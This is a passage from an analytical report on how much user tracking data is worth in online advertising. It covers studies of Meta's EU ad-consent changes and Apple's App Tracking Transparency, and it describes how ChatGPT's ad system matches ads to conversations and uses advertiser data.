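This was not a controlled test either, because the newspaper changed its sales channels and its targeting together. Its European ad revenue might have grown faster if it had changed neither. The newspaper also has a famous name and its own sales staff, and advertisers that buy from it directly may care more about appearing in *The New York Times* than about which reader sees the ad. A small site that depends on exchanges has neither advantage. The case is reasonable evidence that the tracking premium was small for one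 prestigious publisher, but it provides no estimate of the premium.

### Meta's less personalized ads

Meta relies less on cookies than these publishers do, because people log in to Facebook and Instagram and leave a long record there. In November 2023, it began asking European users to either pay for an ad-free version or consent to the use of their data for advertising. According to The Current, a trade publication, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding against Meta in June 2024 under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms. The Commission objected that users who refused consent had no equivalent free version with less personalized ads.

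Meta responded that November by cutting the price of its subscription and adding a free option with "less personalized ads", as Fortune (2024) reported. These ads depend mainly on what the person views in the current session, along with basic facts such as age, gender and location. Some can't be skipped for a few seconds. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million, while it continued to review the new option. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) announced that from January 2026, Meta would let users choose between sharing all their data for fully personalized ads and sharing less data for more limited personalization.

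During 2025, Meta warned investors that changes required by the Commission could significantly reduce its European revenue, but it gave no figure. A company negotiating with a regulator has reason to emphasize the cost. The Commission planned to collect evidence from Meta and others on the effect of the new choice and how many people take it up, according to Thurrott's *Meta to Offer New Ad Preferences in the EU*. Neither the warning nor the plan shows how much revenue Meta earns from the data.

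Meta's loss depends on how many people choose the new option and how much less their ads earn. If those ads earn half as much, Meta loses 5% of its EU ad revenue when 10% of users choose them and 30% when 60% do. The wording and layout of the choice can therefore matter as much as the tracking premium. The same applies to any service that asks Europeans to opt in to personalized ads, as ChatGPT does.

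Even accurate revenue figures from Meta would be hard to interpret. Like the Americans who opted out through AdChoices, people who choose less personalized ads may differ from those who don't, and unskippable ads may make up for some of the revenue lost through weaker targeting. The subscription price doesn't measure the value of the data either, because subscribers pay to remove all ads.

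## Apple's tracking prompt and the value of data to advertisers

While the European rules affect how Meta uses data from Facebook and Instagram, Apple's App Tracking Transparency (ATT) affects the data that Meta and other app companies get from elsewhere. Since late April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission to track people across other companies' apps and sites, and most people refuse. Several studies of the change measure advertisers' sales, which can show what the data are worth to advertisers.

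### What the prompt cut off

Apple gives each iPhone a random number for advertising. Before ATT, apps could read it unless the phone's owner had switched this off. If someone tapped a shoe ad on Instagram and bought a pair in the shop's own app, that app would send Meta a record of the sale with the phone's number, and Meta could match the number to the ad. Under ATT, if the buyer refuses tracking, neither Meta nor the shop can easily connect the sale to the ad. Apps could also use the number to learn which other apps a person used, and choose ads accordingly.

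Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023), in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, measured the drop in tracking using records from an ad-buying platform that receives offers for about 30 billion ads a day. In the United States, the share of iPhone ads that came with the phone's advertising ID number fell from an average of 73% before the prompt to 18% afterwards. The table breaks down the change using one day before the prompt and one day after.

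| Step | April 1, 2021 | March 31, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| User is an adult (apps can't track children) | 93% | 93% |
| Of these, hasn't blocked tracking for the whole phone | 79% | 54% |
| Of these, the app asks permission | not required | 93% |
| Of these, the user agrees | not required | 36% |
| Share of ads that advertisers can track | 74% | 17% |

The change lasted into 2023, when advertisers could track 17% of Apple users and 91% of Android users in the app data that Laub and colleagues used.

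ATT is easier to study than the GDPR because every app had to use the same prompt, Apple could remove apps that didn't comply, and Android phones provide a comparison group. However, the prompt is about to change in Germany. In August 2026, the country's competition authority gave Apple four months to drop the word "tracking" and let apps explain why they want the data, according to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany*.

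### Fewer clicks on Meta's ads

The main study of advertisers is *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, by Aridor, Che, Hollenbeck, Kaiser and McCarthy, in *Management Science*. It compares two kinds of Meta ad campaign, those aimed at people likely to click on an ad and those aimed at people likely to buy something. Meta needs only its own records to find likely clickers, but to find likely buyers it shows the ad to some people, learns from the shop which of them bought, and looks for similar people. ATT removed many of the shops' reports, so it should have hurt purchase campaigns more than click campaigns.

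A draft of the study, Aridor, Che and colleagues (2024), compares purchase campaigns with click campaigns run by the same advertisers. After ATT, the share of people who clicked fell by 0.52 percentage points in purchase campaigns relative to click campaigns. From a starting rate of 1.4%, that is a 37% drop, the same figure as in the published article.

Clicks are a useful measure of a purchase campaign here because Meta can still count them, while ATT, like the GDPR, hid some sales that still took place. In the draft, the cost per recorded purchase rose by about 50%, but nobody can tell how much of that rise was real and how much came from unrecorded sales. The fall in clicks suggests that Meta was now showing these ads to less interested people.

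Sales did not necessarily fall by 37%, because people who click don't always buy. The comparison may also overstate the damage, because the two kinds of campaign compete for the same screen space. When purchase campaigns got worse at targeting, click campaigns may have reached some of the better prospects.

### Lost sales at firms that relied on Meta

Sales are a better measure of what advertisers lost. The published article estimates that firms that relied on Meta lost between 8% and 40% of their revenue relative to less exposed firms, depending on the method. Small firms bore most of the loss.

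The 2024 draft explains the basic comparison. It uses sales records from 1,801 online shops, collected by Grips Intelligence, an analytics company. The shops fall into two halves according to how much of their revenue came from visits through Facebook or Instagram in the year before ATT. Aridor and colleagues then compared how each half's revenue changed over the next 18 months. They used the logarithm of revenue, and the difference between the halves was −0.463. Converted to a percentage,

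e^(−0.463) − 1 = −37%

Some earlier versions reported this figure as the single estimate of the effect on revenue. The June 2024 draft gives 39%, but its coefficient works out to 37%. The figure depends on one way of sorting firms and one statistical model, whereas the published range shows how much the estimate changes with the method. It is also unrelated to the 37% fall in clicks.

The draft's other results, converted in the same way, show where the loss is concentrated.

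| Firms compared | Revenue relative to less exposed firms |
|---|---|
| All firms | −37% |
| All firms, allowing each product category its own trend | −33% |
| Smaller half | −68% |
| Larger half | +17%, not statistically significant |
| All firms, sorted by share of sales from iPhones instead | −41% |

A model that uses the logarithm of sales gives small and large shops equal weight. Shops in the data averaged $4.9 million a month in sales, but the median was only $359,000. If the smaller half lost heavily and the larger half lost nothing, total sales would have fallen by far less than 37%.

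The 68% is hard to believe as an effect of ATT alone. The median shop got only about 1% of its revenue from visits through Facebook or Instagram, so a shop could count as heavily exposed with little more than that. These records credit each sale to the buyer's last route to the site, so they miss people who saw an ad on Instagram and later searched for the shop on Google. Even so, few shops can have depended on tracking on Meta for two thirds of their sales. The pandemic is another possible cause. Online shopping boomed in the year before ATT, and small shops that sold through social media may have grown the most and then fallen back the most. Aridor and colleagues found that sales in the two halves hadn't been diverging before the prompt, but this doesn't rule out a boom that ended at about the same time. The lower part of the published range is therefore more plausible than the upper.

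A smaller dataset, covering 222 firms that sell through Shopify, gives better evidence that ATT did some harm. Firms that spent more of their ad budget on Meta got 28.5% fewer orders from new customers, relative to the others. Orders from repeat customers showed no clear change. We would expect this if Meta had become worse at finding buyers, since shops can reach existing customers by email.

Firms that advertised heavily on Meta moved about 5 percentage points of their ad spending to Google, so the losses are what remained after this adjustment. The losses are also measured relative to less exposed firms. A runner who no longer sees one shop's ad may instead buy shoes from a less exposed shop, which widens the gap between the two groups without reducing total sales.

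Maximilian Kaiser, one of the study's five economists, has a potential conflict of interest because he is director of data science at Grips. According to University of Hamburg Business School's *Apple's ATT leads to significant revenue losses for SMEs* (2025), France's competition authority used the study's findings against Apple and fined the company €150 million over the prompt.

### Sales that would have happened anyway

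Advertisers usually judge an ad by counting people who clicked on it and then bought. The economists Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015), showed that this can credit ads with visits that would have happened anyway. They worked with eBay, which was paying for ads beside searches for its own name. When eBay stopped buying those ads on one search engine, people clicked on the free link to eBay instead, which replaced 99.5% of the lost traffic.

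They then switched off eBay's other search ads in randomly chosen parts of the United States. The ads had increased purchases by new and occasional customers, but most of the money went on clicks by regular customers, who would have bought anyway, so eBay lost money on the ads overall. A less famous shop might well have gained from the same ads, since fewer people would have found it without them. Still, the result qualifies the claim that search ads work best because people see them just after showing that they want something, since those people may already have been about to buy.

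Experiments like eBay's can avoid this error, but they need enormous numbers of people. Suppose a shop sells $10 of goods per person on average, with a standard deviation of $100, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. A campaign costs 20 cents per person. If half of each sale is profit, the campaign breaks even when it raises sales by 40 cents per person. The shop shows the ad to a million people and compares them with another million who don't see it. The standard error of the difference in sales is

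$100 × √(2/1,000,000) = $0.14

For a campaign that exactly breaks even, the 95% confidence interval would typically run from about 12 to 68 cents. Even after an experiment on two million people, the shop couldn't tell whether it had lost 69% of its money or made a 69% profit. Lewis and Rao found about this much noise in 25 large experiments, where the median confidence interval for the return on the ads was more than 100 percentage points wide (*The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, 2015).

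Better data about users doesn't remove the need for randomized experiments to measure an ad's effect. In *Close Enough?* (2023), Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer used 663 Facebook experiments to check whether statistical methods could get the same answers without random assignment. For purchases and similar outcomes, the median ad raised the total by 5%. The better of the two methods put the median at 24%, even with more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. A tracking system that counts sales after ads can therefore make ads look several times as effective as they are.

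### An experiment with 70,000 advertisers

This is why the most useful study of off-site data comes from inside Meta. Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, measured incremental customers, the people who bought because of an ad, with and without the data. The experiment covered more than 70,000 advertisers and worked as follows:

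1. Meta took a small part of the traffic from live campaigns that were looking for buyers. Whenever an ad won its auction, Meta withheld it from a random 10% of people and showed them the runner-up's ad.
2. In another small part of the traffic, Meta's software looked for people likely to click instead of people likely to buy. It again withheld the ad from a random 10%.
3. The advertisers' own sites and apps continued to report purchases by everyone. The researchers could therefore count the extra customers per dollar under each kind of targeting.

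With off-site data, the median cost of an incremental customer was $38.16. Without that data, it would rise by 31% to $49.93 at the median loss of effectiveness. Earlier versions of the paper put the increase at 37% and then 35%, so the widely repeated figure of over a third is out of date. At the higher cost, each dollar brings in 24% fewer customers. If advertisers paid in proportion to the customers they gained, Meta would lose 24% of its revenue from these ads, which is equivalent to a tracking premium of 31% over revenue without the data.

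Even with the best targeting, many recorded buyers would have bought without the ad. In the 2022 draft, Wernerfelt and colleagues report an average of 76 buyers among 22,352 people whom Meta tried to show the ad, and 7 among the 2,483 from whom it withheld the ad. The first group was nine times as large, so about 63 of its 76 buyers would have bought anyway. Only about a sixth bought because of the ad, though the averages are rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from a tenth to a quarter.

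The 31% figure describes a typical advertiser better than it describes advertisers as a whole. Wernerfelt and colleagues give both medians and averages in 2023 slides with slightly older results. The median advertiser gained 23.8 incremental customers per $1,000 spent, and the median loss without off-site data was 6.2 customers, or 26%. The average gain was 90.4 customers and the average loss was 7.0, or 8%. The average gain is far above the median because a minority of advertisers got extremely good results from their ads. If every advertiser spent the same amount, losing the data would reduce the total number of incremental customers by 8%, even though a typical advertiser would lose about a quarter of its own.

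There are also reasons to think the estimate is somewhat high. The median number of buyers per experiment was seven in the group that could see the ad and zero in the group that couldn't, so the result depends heavily on the statistical method used to combine the experiments. The 2022 draft also kept only campaigns with at least 50 purchases a week in the group with normal targeting. Some campaigns will have reached that threshold by luck, which makes the other group look worse by comparison. Two of the four researchers worked at Meta, which has an interest in the result, although random assignment limits how much that could affect it.

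The experiment doesn't reproduce ATT either. After ATT, Meta estimated the sales it could no longer observe and kept showing ads to likely buyers, rather than switching to people likely to click, as it did in the experiment. Aridor and colleagues therefore expect the experiment to overstate ATT's effect on advertisers. However, the experiment let Meta keep its other off-site information about users, some of which ATT removed, so it could also understate the effect.

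Off-site data also helped Meta find customers who came back. When Wernerfelt and colleagues checked purchases six months later, each long-term customer cost advertisers 16% more without the data. Small advertisers lost more than large ones, as in the study of online shops.

### What app makers lost

Apps that carry ads also lost revenue. In February 2022, American iPhone ads that came with the advertising number sold for 51% more than other ads in the same app, equivalent to a revenue loss of 34% per untracked ad. Kraft and colleagues combined this premium with the fall in the share of trackable ads:

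(0.17 × 1.51 + 0.83) / (0.74 × 1.51 + 0.26) − 1 = −21%

App makers' ad revenue from American iPhone users would therefore have fallen by about a fifth. Across 19 countries, the fall averaged about 15% and ranged from 5% in Romania to 26% in Brazil. The loss is smaller when Android phones are included. *Economic Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework (ATT)* (Kraft, Skiera and Koschella, 2023), a conference paper with a slightly lower estimate for iPhones, found that American app makers' total ad revenue fell by 9.8%.

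These losses are calculated rather than taken from app makers' records, and all the prices come from one month after ATT, when trackable iPhones were scarce. If scarcity had raised the price of reaching them, the premium was smaller before the prompt, and the true loss was smaller than the estimate. The loss could also be larger, if advertisers moved money from iPhones to Android and the price of untracked iPhone ads fell. According to PPC Land, developers reported somewhat larger losses to the UK's competition regulator, around 25% to 30% of revenue or more. But they had reason to complain, and those who answered may not have been typical.

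*Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2023, last revised June 2026) found that the number of iPhone apps fell briefly after the change and soon recovered, even though ads paid much less. Developers used slightly fewer advertising tools and slightly more payment tools. The paper compared apps on Apple's store with apps on Google's over 18 months around the change.

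In March 2026 slides, Cheyre and colleagues show a fall of about 16% in the number of new iPhone apps relative to Android. This is the only effect that is too large to call trivial by their own standard, and the number of new apps recovered within weeks. They didn't observe developers' profits or ad revenue, so their findings don't contradict a loss of a fifth. A developer may keep an app in the store even when it earns less, because doing so costs little.

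*The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency on App Monetization*, by the economist Reinhold Kesler, examines more closely whether apps switched to charging users. PPC Land reports that the version revised in July 2026 covers more than 580,000 iPhone apps. ATT raised the share of apps with an upfront price by 0.071 percentage points, or about one app in 1,400, and the share offering in-app purchases by 0.104 points. These estimates use data from February to December 2021. The paper's four years of evidence come from later snapshots of the same apps, in which the share of paid apps rose for two years and then fell below where it began.

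Developers changed what data they collected. Among the apps that survived to 2025, the share that said they collected data tied to an identified user rose from 10.4% to 24.1%. Better disclosure explains part of this rise, because many apps had no privacy label in 2021. But apps that entered the store after ATT also report collecting such data more often than older ones, especially names and email addresses. A company can use an email address to recognize the same person elsewhere, much as it once used the phone's device identifier. Kesler, Skiera and colleagues (2025) found another incentive to keep collecting data. Apps that violated their own disclosures about device identifiers earned at least 10% more ad revenue than they would have by complying.

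*Is data privacy a losing game?* (Duch-Brown, Genakos and Lyu, 2026) compared leading iPhone and Android games and found that iPhone games' revenue rose after Apple introduced its tracking prompt. Developers redesigned the menus where players buy extras and released more major updates. But fewer new games appeared, and the market became more concentrated. The gains came from purchases, so they show that some large developers could earn more from this alternative to ads than they had been earning. They don't show that ads without tracking earned as much as before.

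### Meta's $10 billion

In early 2022, Meta estimated that Apple's tracking prompt would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year, or 8% to 9% of its 2021 revenue of $117.9 billion. Outsiders can't check the estimate, because it compares Meta's revenue with what the company thinks it would otherwise have earned. Meta also had reason to blame Apple, since it had campaigned against the prompt and was losing users' attention to TikTok.

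The size of the loss is plausible, though. If a typical purchase campaign became 24% less effective without off-site data, and perhaps half of Meta's revenue came from affected phones and campaigns, Meta would lose 12% of its revenue before it adapted. Advertisers also moved about 5 percentage points of their budgets to Google, which suggests a loss of several percent.

Pixel Envy's *Ad Tech Revenue Statements Indicate Unclear Effects of App Tracking Transparency*, a 2022 blog post, argues against blaming Apple for ad companies' revenue problems. North America is the only region where iPhones outnumber Android phones, so ATT should have hurt ad companies most there. But in the first full quarter after ATT began, the social media company Snap's revenue grew by 60% in North America and 57% overall. When Meta's quarterly revenue fell for the first time, in 2022, it fell by about $1 billion in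 Europe and only $600 million in the United States and Canada.

This is good evidence that ATT wasn't the only cause, but it does little to show how large ATT's effect was. Snap might have grown faster without the prompt. ATT applied in Europe too, and the strong dollar reduced the value of Meta's European sales that year. A regional comparison would need to remove the effects of currency changes, the end of the pandemic boom and competition from TikTok.

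Meta's annual results show how it recovered.

| Year | Revenue | Change in number of ads shown | Change in average price per ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $116.6 billion | +18% | −16% |
| 2023 | $134.9 billion | +28% | −9% |
| 2024 | $164.5 billion | +11% | +10% |

One explanation for Meta's recovery is that it rebuilt its targeting, using more machine learning and its own records of what people watch and click. Meta emphasized this explanation, and the higher ad prices of 2024 are consistent with it. But in 2023, revenue grew by 16% while ad prices were still falling. That year's growth came from showing more ads, many of them between short videos, where ads sold for less. Chinese retailers seeking customers abroad accounted for about 5 of the 16 percentage points. The first year of recovery is therefore better evidence for the value of longer use and new advertisers than for a technical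 replacement for tracking.

Meta still gets some off-site data, because businesses can send it records of purchases on their websites. EMARKETER's *Meta expands use of off-site data to personalize feeds* reports that Meta now also uses such records to choose what appears in people's feeds and to inform its AI's responses. Meta's recovery therefore shows that a platform with billions of users could lose a good part of its off-site data and still grow, but not that the data had little value.

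### Better targeting or better measurement?

Off-site data may be worth more to advertisers as a record of what people did after seeing an ad than as a way to choose who sees it.

Wernerfelt and colleagues' experiment supports this. Meta's software used the same information about each user in both parts of the test, and the only difference was whether it predicted purchases or clicks. The 31% is therefore the value of learning from past sales which kinds of people buy, not the value of knowing each person's browsing history. This agrees with Laub and colleagues' finding that recognizing a browser adds far more to an ad's price than a general list of interests does.

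This makes targeting hard to separate from measurement. A report that someone bought shoes helps measure one ad and target the next. The fall in clicks after ATT shows that Meta's targeting got worse, not just its measurement. But the targeting may have got worse mainly because Meta could no longer use sales reports to improve it.

As Google's search test suggested, better measurement can also raise a platform's revenue without making any ad more effective. If an advertiser will pay $20 for each sale an ad produces, and the platform can trace only six of ten such sales to the ad, the platform loses $80. Tracing the other four may also help the advertiser, which might otherwise spend too little on an ad that works.

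But if eight of the ten people would have bought anyway, the ad is worth only $40, and better tracking makes the advertiser overpay by more. The advertiser could find this out only by comparing these people with others who didn't see the ad, and few of Meta's advertisers run such a comparison. A platform therefore has a strong reason to collect purchase records, but less reason to help advertisers learn which purchases its ads caused.

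None of the ATT studies separates these effects. Separating them would require a platform to randomly vary whether its software can use people's off-site history, whether it can learn from their later purchases, and whether advertisers see the resulting sales counts. For now, the best reading is that much of the value of off-site data to advertisers comes from the record of who bought after seeing an ad. An AI assistant company can get that record without building a long history of each user, as long as advertisers send it their sales data, which ChatGPT's purchase-tracking tools let them do.

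## How AI assistants choose ads and which user data they use

ChatGPT is the best-documented AI assistant that carries ads. OpenAI started testing them in the United States on February 9, 2026. By October 21 they had reached 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that ads may appear on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, but not on the more expensive or business plans. OpenAI shows no ads to accounts it believes belong to people under 18. It judges this from the age people give, how long the account has existed, when they use it and what they talk about. Temporary Chats, which don't use or update ChatGPT's memory, have no ads. Free users can also turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and no image generation.

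Advertisers in the United States could reach logged-out users through OpenAI's ads by May, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*. OpenAI has no saved chats for these users, so it has to rely mostly on the current conversation. *LLM Ads Explained* (2026) describes the ads as reaching only logged-in users, which was true of the first test.

### From conversation to ad

Suppose someone asks which running shoes suit flat feet. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes what happens next:

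1. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the system can find a suitable ad even if it shares no words with the conversation.
2. A language model trained for this job interprets the conversation and nominates ads. It can combine details from several messages, such as "I run on roads" in the first and "under $80" in the fifth.
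3. Other software checks whether each ad is relevant and likely to interest the user. It also applies the advertiser's targeting and budget and OpenAI's policies, and removes duplicates.
4. An auction picks the ad and sets the price.
5. A last check drops ads that are unsuitable or arrive too late. A different model writes a neutral introduction, and the ad appears below the answer with a label.

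Advertisers write "context hints" instead of buying keywords as they do on a search engine. Each hint describes, in up to 280 characters, the conversations where their product would be relevant, such as "people training for a first marathon who need supportive shoes". The hints guide the matching but don't guarantee that the ad will appear in any particular conversation.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, written for advertisers, calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and second-price. OpenAI doesn't give the formula there, but search engines have long used a version in which each ad's score is its bid times its relevance:

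price per click = runner-up's score / winner's relevance

Suppose relevance is the expected number of clicks per thousand showings. A specialist shoe shop bids $4 a click and has 9 expected clicks, so its score is 4 × 9 = 36. A department store bids $5 and has 6 expected clicks, so its score is 30. The shop wins and pays the store's score divided by its own expected clicks, 30/9, or $3.33 a click. OpenAI therefore earns $30 per thousand showings.

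Now suppose the shop's 9 clicks per thousand is an average of two kinds of user. Half have hidden the shop's ads before and would click 6 times per thousand, and half like the shop and would click 12 times. If OpenAI uses that history, the store wins the first group at $4.00 a click, and OpenAI earns $24 per thousand. The shop wins the second group at $2.50 a click, and OpenAI earns $30. Average revenue falls to $27, although users see ads that suit them better. As with the runners and gardeners, more data lowers revenue when only two advertisers compete, but with more bidders it could raise revenue.

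In an independent study, *Technical breakdown of OpenAI's ChatGPT advertising platform and attribution system*, Buchodi recorded the data that passed between ChatGPT and phones whose owners had agreed to take part. The ads arrived in the same stream of data as the answer. According to AI Beat (2026), the images came from OpenAI's servers, not the shops', so displaying a shop's ad doesn't by itself make the user's phone contact the shop.

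OpenAI says that separate systems write the answer and choose the ad. The shared stream is consistent with this, since two systems can send their output over one connection. But a study of traffic can't confirm it, because OpenAI chooses the ad on its own servers.

### Six kinds of data

OpenAI can use several kinds of data, and the defaults differ between the United States and the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

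| Data | Example | United States | EEA and Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Asks about shoes for flat feet | used | used |
| General context | Rough location, device type | used | used |
| Ad history | Hid or clicked on an ad | used unless the user turns personalization off | only if the user opts in |
| Past chats and memory | Planned a marathon last month | used unless the user turns this off | only if the user opts in |
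| Customer lists | Email addresses of a shop's past buyers | available to advertisers | OpenAI tells advertisers to avoid them for now |
| Purchases elsewhere | Bought shoes from an advertiser | used to measure and improve ads | used to personalize ads only if the user opts in |

In the United States, ChatGPT used past chats and ad history to choose ads from the first day of the test, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). American users can turn off all personalization or just the use of past chats and memory. For other countries, OpenAI says the use of data from beyond the current conversation depends on the country and the user's settings.

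PPC Land (2026) reports that OpenAI emailed European users on August 15 to say that ads were coming and would not be personalized at first. OpenAI promised to ask each user to opt in before personalizing their ads. In October, its help page still listed personalized ads as unavailable in the EEA and Switzerland.

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) gives the legal basis for this split. OpenAI relies on consent for personalized ads. For "generic" ads, which use the current chat, location, time of day and device type, it relies on "legitimate interests", a GDPR basis that doesn't require asking users first. The policy also covers the UK, where OpenAI hasn't ruled out personalized ads, so UK users should have to consent to them too.

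For years, Meta resisted asking users for consent to personalized ads. Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe* recounts how Meta first argued that these ads were part of its contract with users, for which regulators fined it €390 million in January 2023. Meta then claimed a legitimate interest. Regulators rejected that too, so OpenAI had little choice but to ask for consent from the start.

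It's hard to predict how many Europeans will opt in. PPC Land cites research that found consent rates of at least 99% on European sites that make people pay if they refuse. OpenAI lets people refuse and still use ChatGPT for free, with contextual ads. Better comparisons are therefore Apple's prompt, which 36% of the Americans who saw it accepted, and the Dutch broadcaster NPO, where about 10% agreed.

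### What advertisers send to OpenAI

ChatGPT's records of its own users are first-party data. During the spring of 2026, OpenAI added customer lists and purchase reports, which are off-site data.

An advertiser can upload its customers' email addresses, phone numbers or Google advertising IDs, and OpenAI matches them with ChatGPT accounts. The advertiser can then show ads only to these people, exclude them, or multiply its bid for them by a factor of 0.1 to 10. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* gives the example of bidding five times as much for people who have engaged with the brand before, which is retargeting, the best-known form of behavioral advertising. A shop that normally bids up to $4 a click would then bid up to $20 for someone who once visited its site and left an email address.

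OpenAI promised in February to prevent narrow targeting. An advertiser needs at least 25,000 matched users to show ads only to people on a list or to raise bids for them. This prevents advertisers from targeting a single person, but a list of 25,000 recent buyers is still a detailed commercial record.

Shops can also report purchases to OpenAI. When someone clicks on a shoe ad, the link carries an encrypted code. If the shop has installed OpenAI's Pixel, a piece of code for websites, the Pixel sends OpenAI a report when that person looks at a product or buys it. The Conversions API lets the shop's own computers send these reports directly, so a browser that blocks tracking code can't stop them.

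On August 17, OpenAI also made "automatic advanced matching" the default for existing Pixels. When a customer types an email address into a form on a shop's site, the Pixel turns it into a scrambled code called a hash. The same address always produces the same hash, so OpenAI can match the customer to an account without receiving the address itself. Like a third-party cookie, the hash can link a purchase to an ad, but it still works if the customer sees the ad on a phone and buys on a laptop.

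OpenAI uses data from outside ChatGPT for its ads business, although it tells users that it chooses ads with "information that stays within ChatGPT". Its American privacy policy states that advertisers and "other data partners" supply information, including about purchases, which OpenAI uses to measure and improve its services, including ads. According to PPC Land, the April 30 version of the policy was the first to state this explicitly. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that by October OpenAI had connected its ads business to LiveRamp, Hightouch and Tealium, whose software makes it easier for companies to send such information.

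OpenAI also shares some user data with marketing partners to find customers on other sites. The Keyword reports that, for free users, OpenAI turns on marketing cookies by default and gives these partners cookie and device identifiers. OpenAI says it also shares information such as whether someone has signed up for the free plan, and that some state laws count this as "targeted advertising". Users can opt out. This sharing doesn't affect which ads appear in ChatGPT.

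### What advertisers can infer

OpenAI promises that advertisers never see chats, memories, names or email addresses, and get only totals such as views and clicks. But it lets advertisers add labels to their links, so a shop can see which group of ads brought a visitor to its site. If that group's context hint was "runners with knee pain on a tight budget" and the visitor buys something under their own name, the shop can guess what that person's chat was about.

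*Attribute Inference from Interactive Targeted Ads* (2026) studies this kind of leak on ad platforms in general. It treats a campaign as a query to the platform's targeting system, with the advertiser inferring users' attributes from who responds. These inferences are unreliable because many people who fit the target never see the ad or ignore it. ChatGPT's hints make them even less reliable, since an ad can appear in conversations that don't closely match the hint. The shop in the example would often guess wrong about an individual customer, but it could learn a lot about its customers as a group.

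### From views to clicks to purchases

The way advertisers pay for ChatGPT ads changed quickly, and each change made data about users more useful to OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| February 9 | Launch in the United States, at $60 per thousand views |
| May 5 | Payment per click, with a suggested bid of $3 to $5 |
| May 14 | Customer lists |
| June 5 | Campaigns that aim for purchases or other conversions |
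| August 17 | Pixels match buyers by hashed contact details by default |
| August 31 | Per-click and outcome-based bidding cover most campaigns |

When advertisers pay per view, OpenAI earns as much from an ad everyone ignores as from one people click, at least until advertisers notice, but under per-click pricing it earns nothing from an ad nobody clicks. At $4 a click, it needs 15 clicks per thousand views to earn the $60 it charged for a thousand views at launch. Anything that helps it predict clicks can therefore raise its revenue. Awan, who leads OpenAI's ads business, told AdExchanger that per-click pricing gives OpenAI itself a reason to improve its targeting.

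In outcome-based campaigns, the advertiser still pays for clicks, but OpenAI's software looks for the clicks most likely to lead to a sale. If a shoe shop will pay $40 for a sale, a click from someone with a 10% chance of buying is worth $4, and one from someone with a 2% chance is worth 80 cents. To tell these people apart, the software needs data on which earlier clicks led to sales. Wernerfelt and colleagues made almost the same comparison at Meta and found that aiming for clicks instead of purchases raised the median cost of an extra customer by 31%. Their result may not apply to assistants, because people who ask an assistant about shoes have already shown an interest in buying them, unlike most people scrolling through Instagram.

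OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) presents the purchase data as good for users too, arguing that stronger signals lead to more relevant ads. That is plausible, but a system optimized for purchases will also favor people who are easy to sell to, whether or not the product suits them.

OpenAI is also working with outside firms to measure the incremental effects of its ads, through experiments that compare places with and without them, much as eBay did. In one of OpenAI's early examples, a firm reported that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each customer gained from ChatGPT ads than for each one gained from its search ads, but that figure counts people who might have joined anyway. Another firm found a statistically significant increase in sales for Dose, a wellness brand. This is better evidence, but it covers only one advertiser, which OpenAI chose to publicize.

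### Is this the web's history again?

Web advertisers first chose which pages to advertise on, and later began tracking individual people. ChatGPT's ads in the US were never purely contextual, because OpenAI used past chats from the start. It later added off-site data, first for measurement and then for targeting, which took about four months. ChatGPT in Europe is closer to the web's sequence, with contextual ads now and personalized ads planned for users who agree.

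Facebook is a closer precedent for OpenAI's ad business than web advertising is. Like OpenAI, Facebook began with what people did on its own service and later let advertisers upload customer lists and report purchases. Each company holds the combined record itself, whereas on the web a cookie lets many companies recognize the same reader. OpenAI therefore has less need to share data, which makes it easier to keep its promise that conversations stay private from advertisers.

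That promise is one of five principles OpenAI has published for its ads. The others are that ads should help pay for wider access to AI, that ads don't influence answers, that users have control over personalization, and that OpenAI doesn't "optimize for time spent". These principles would rule out selling conversations and training ChatGPT to keep people chatting so that they see more ads. But they don't limit how much OpenAI may learn about its users, apart from the settings users can change, so a company could follow all five and still collect a complete record of what each user buys.

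### What other companies do

Since December 16, 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to help choose which posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Meta gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and later sees ads for hiking boots. This is behavioral advertising based on what people say to the assistant. Meta said it wouldn't use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to choose ads, and it initially excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea. People elsewhere couldn't opt out except by not using the assistant.

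Google places ads in AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI-written answers in its search engine, and Microsoft places them in its assistant, Copilot. Both companies take these ads from campaigns that advertisers already run, according to *LLM Ads Explained*. Google and Microsoft have a big advantage over OpenAI because they already have the advertisers and years of data about which clicks lead to sales. In December 2025, a Google ad executive said that the company's separate Gemini app had no ads and that there were no plans to add any. Perplexity, an AI search company, tried ads and gave them up.

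Amazon sells ads in its shopping assistant, Rufus. It doesn't need a tracking pixel to learn whether someone bought the advertised product, because the sale usually happens on its own site. In August 2025, Elon Musk told advertisers that xAI planned to let them pay to appear in suggestions from its assistant, Grok. This would put ads inside Grok's answers, which OpenAI rules out for its own assistant.

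| Company | Where the ad appears | Main data beyond the current conversation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Below ChatGPT's answer | Past chats, ad history, advertisers' lists and purchase reports |
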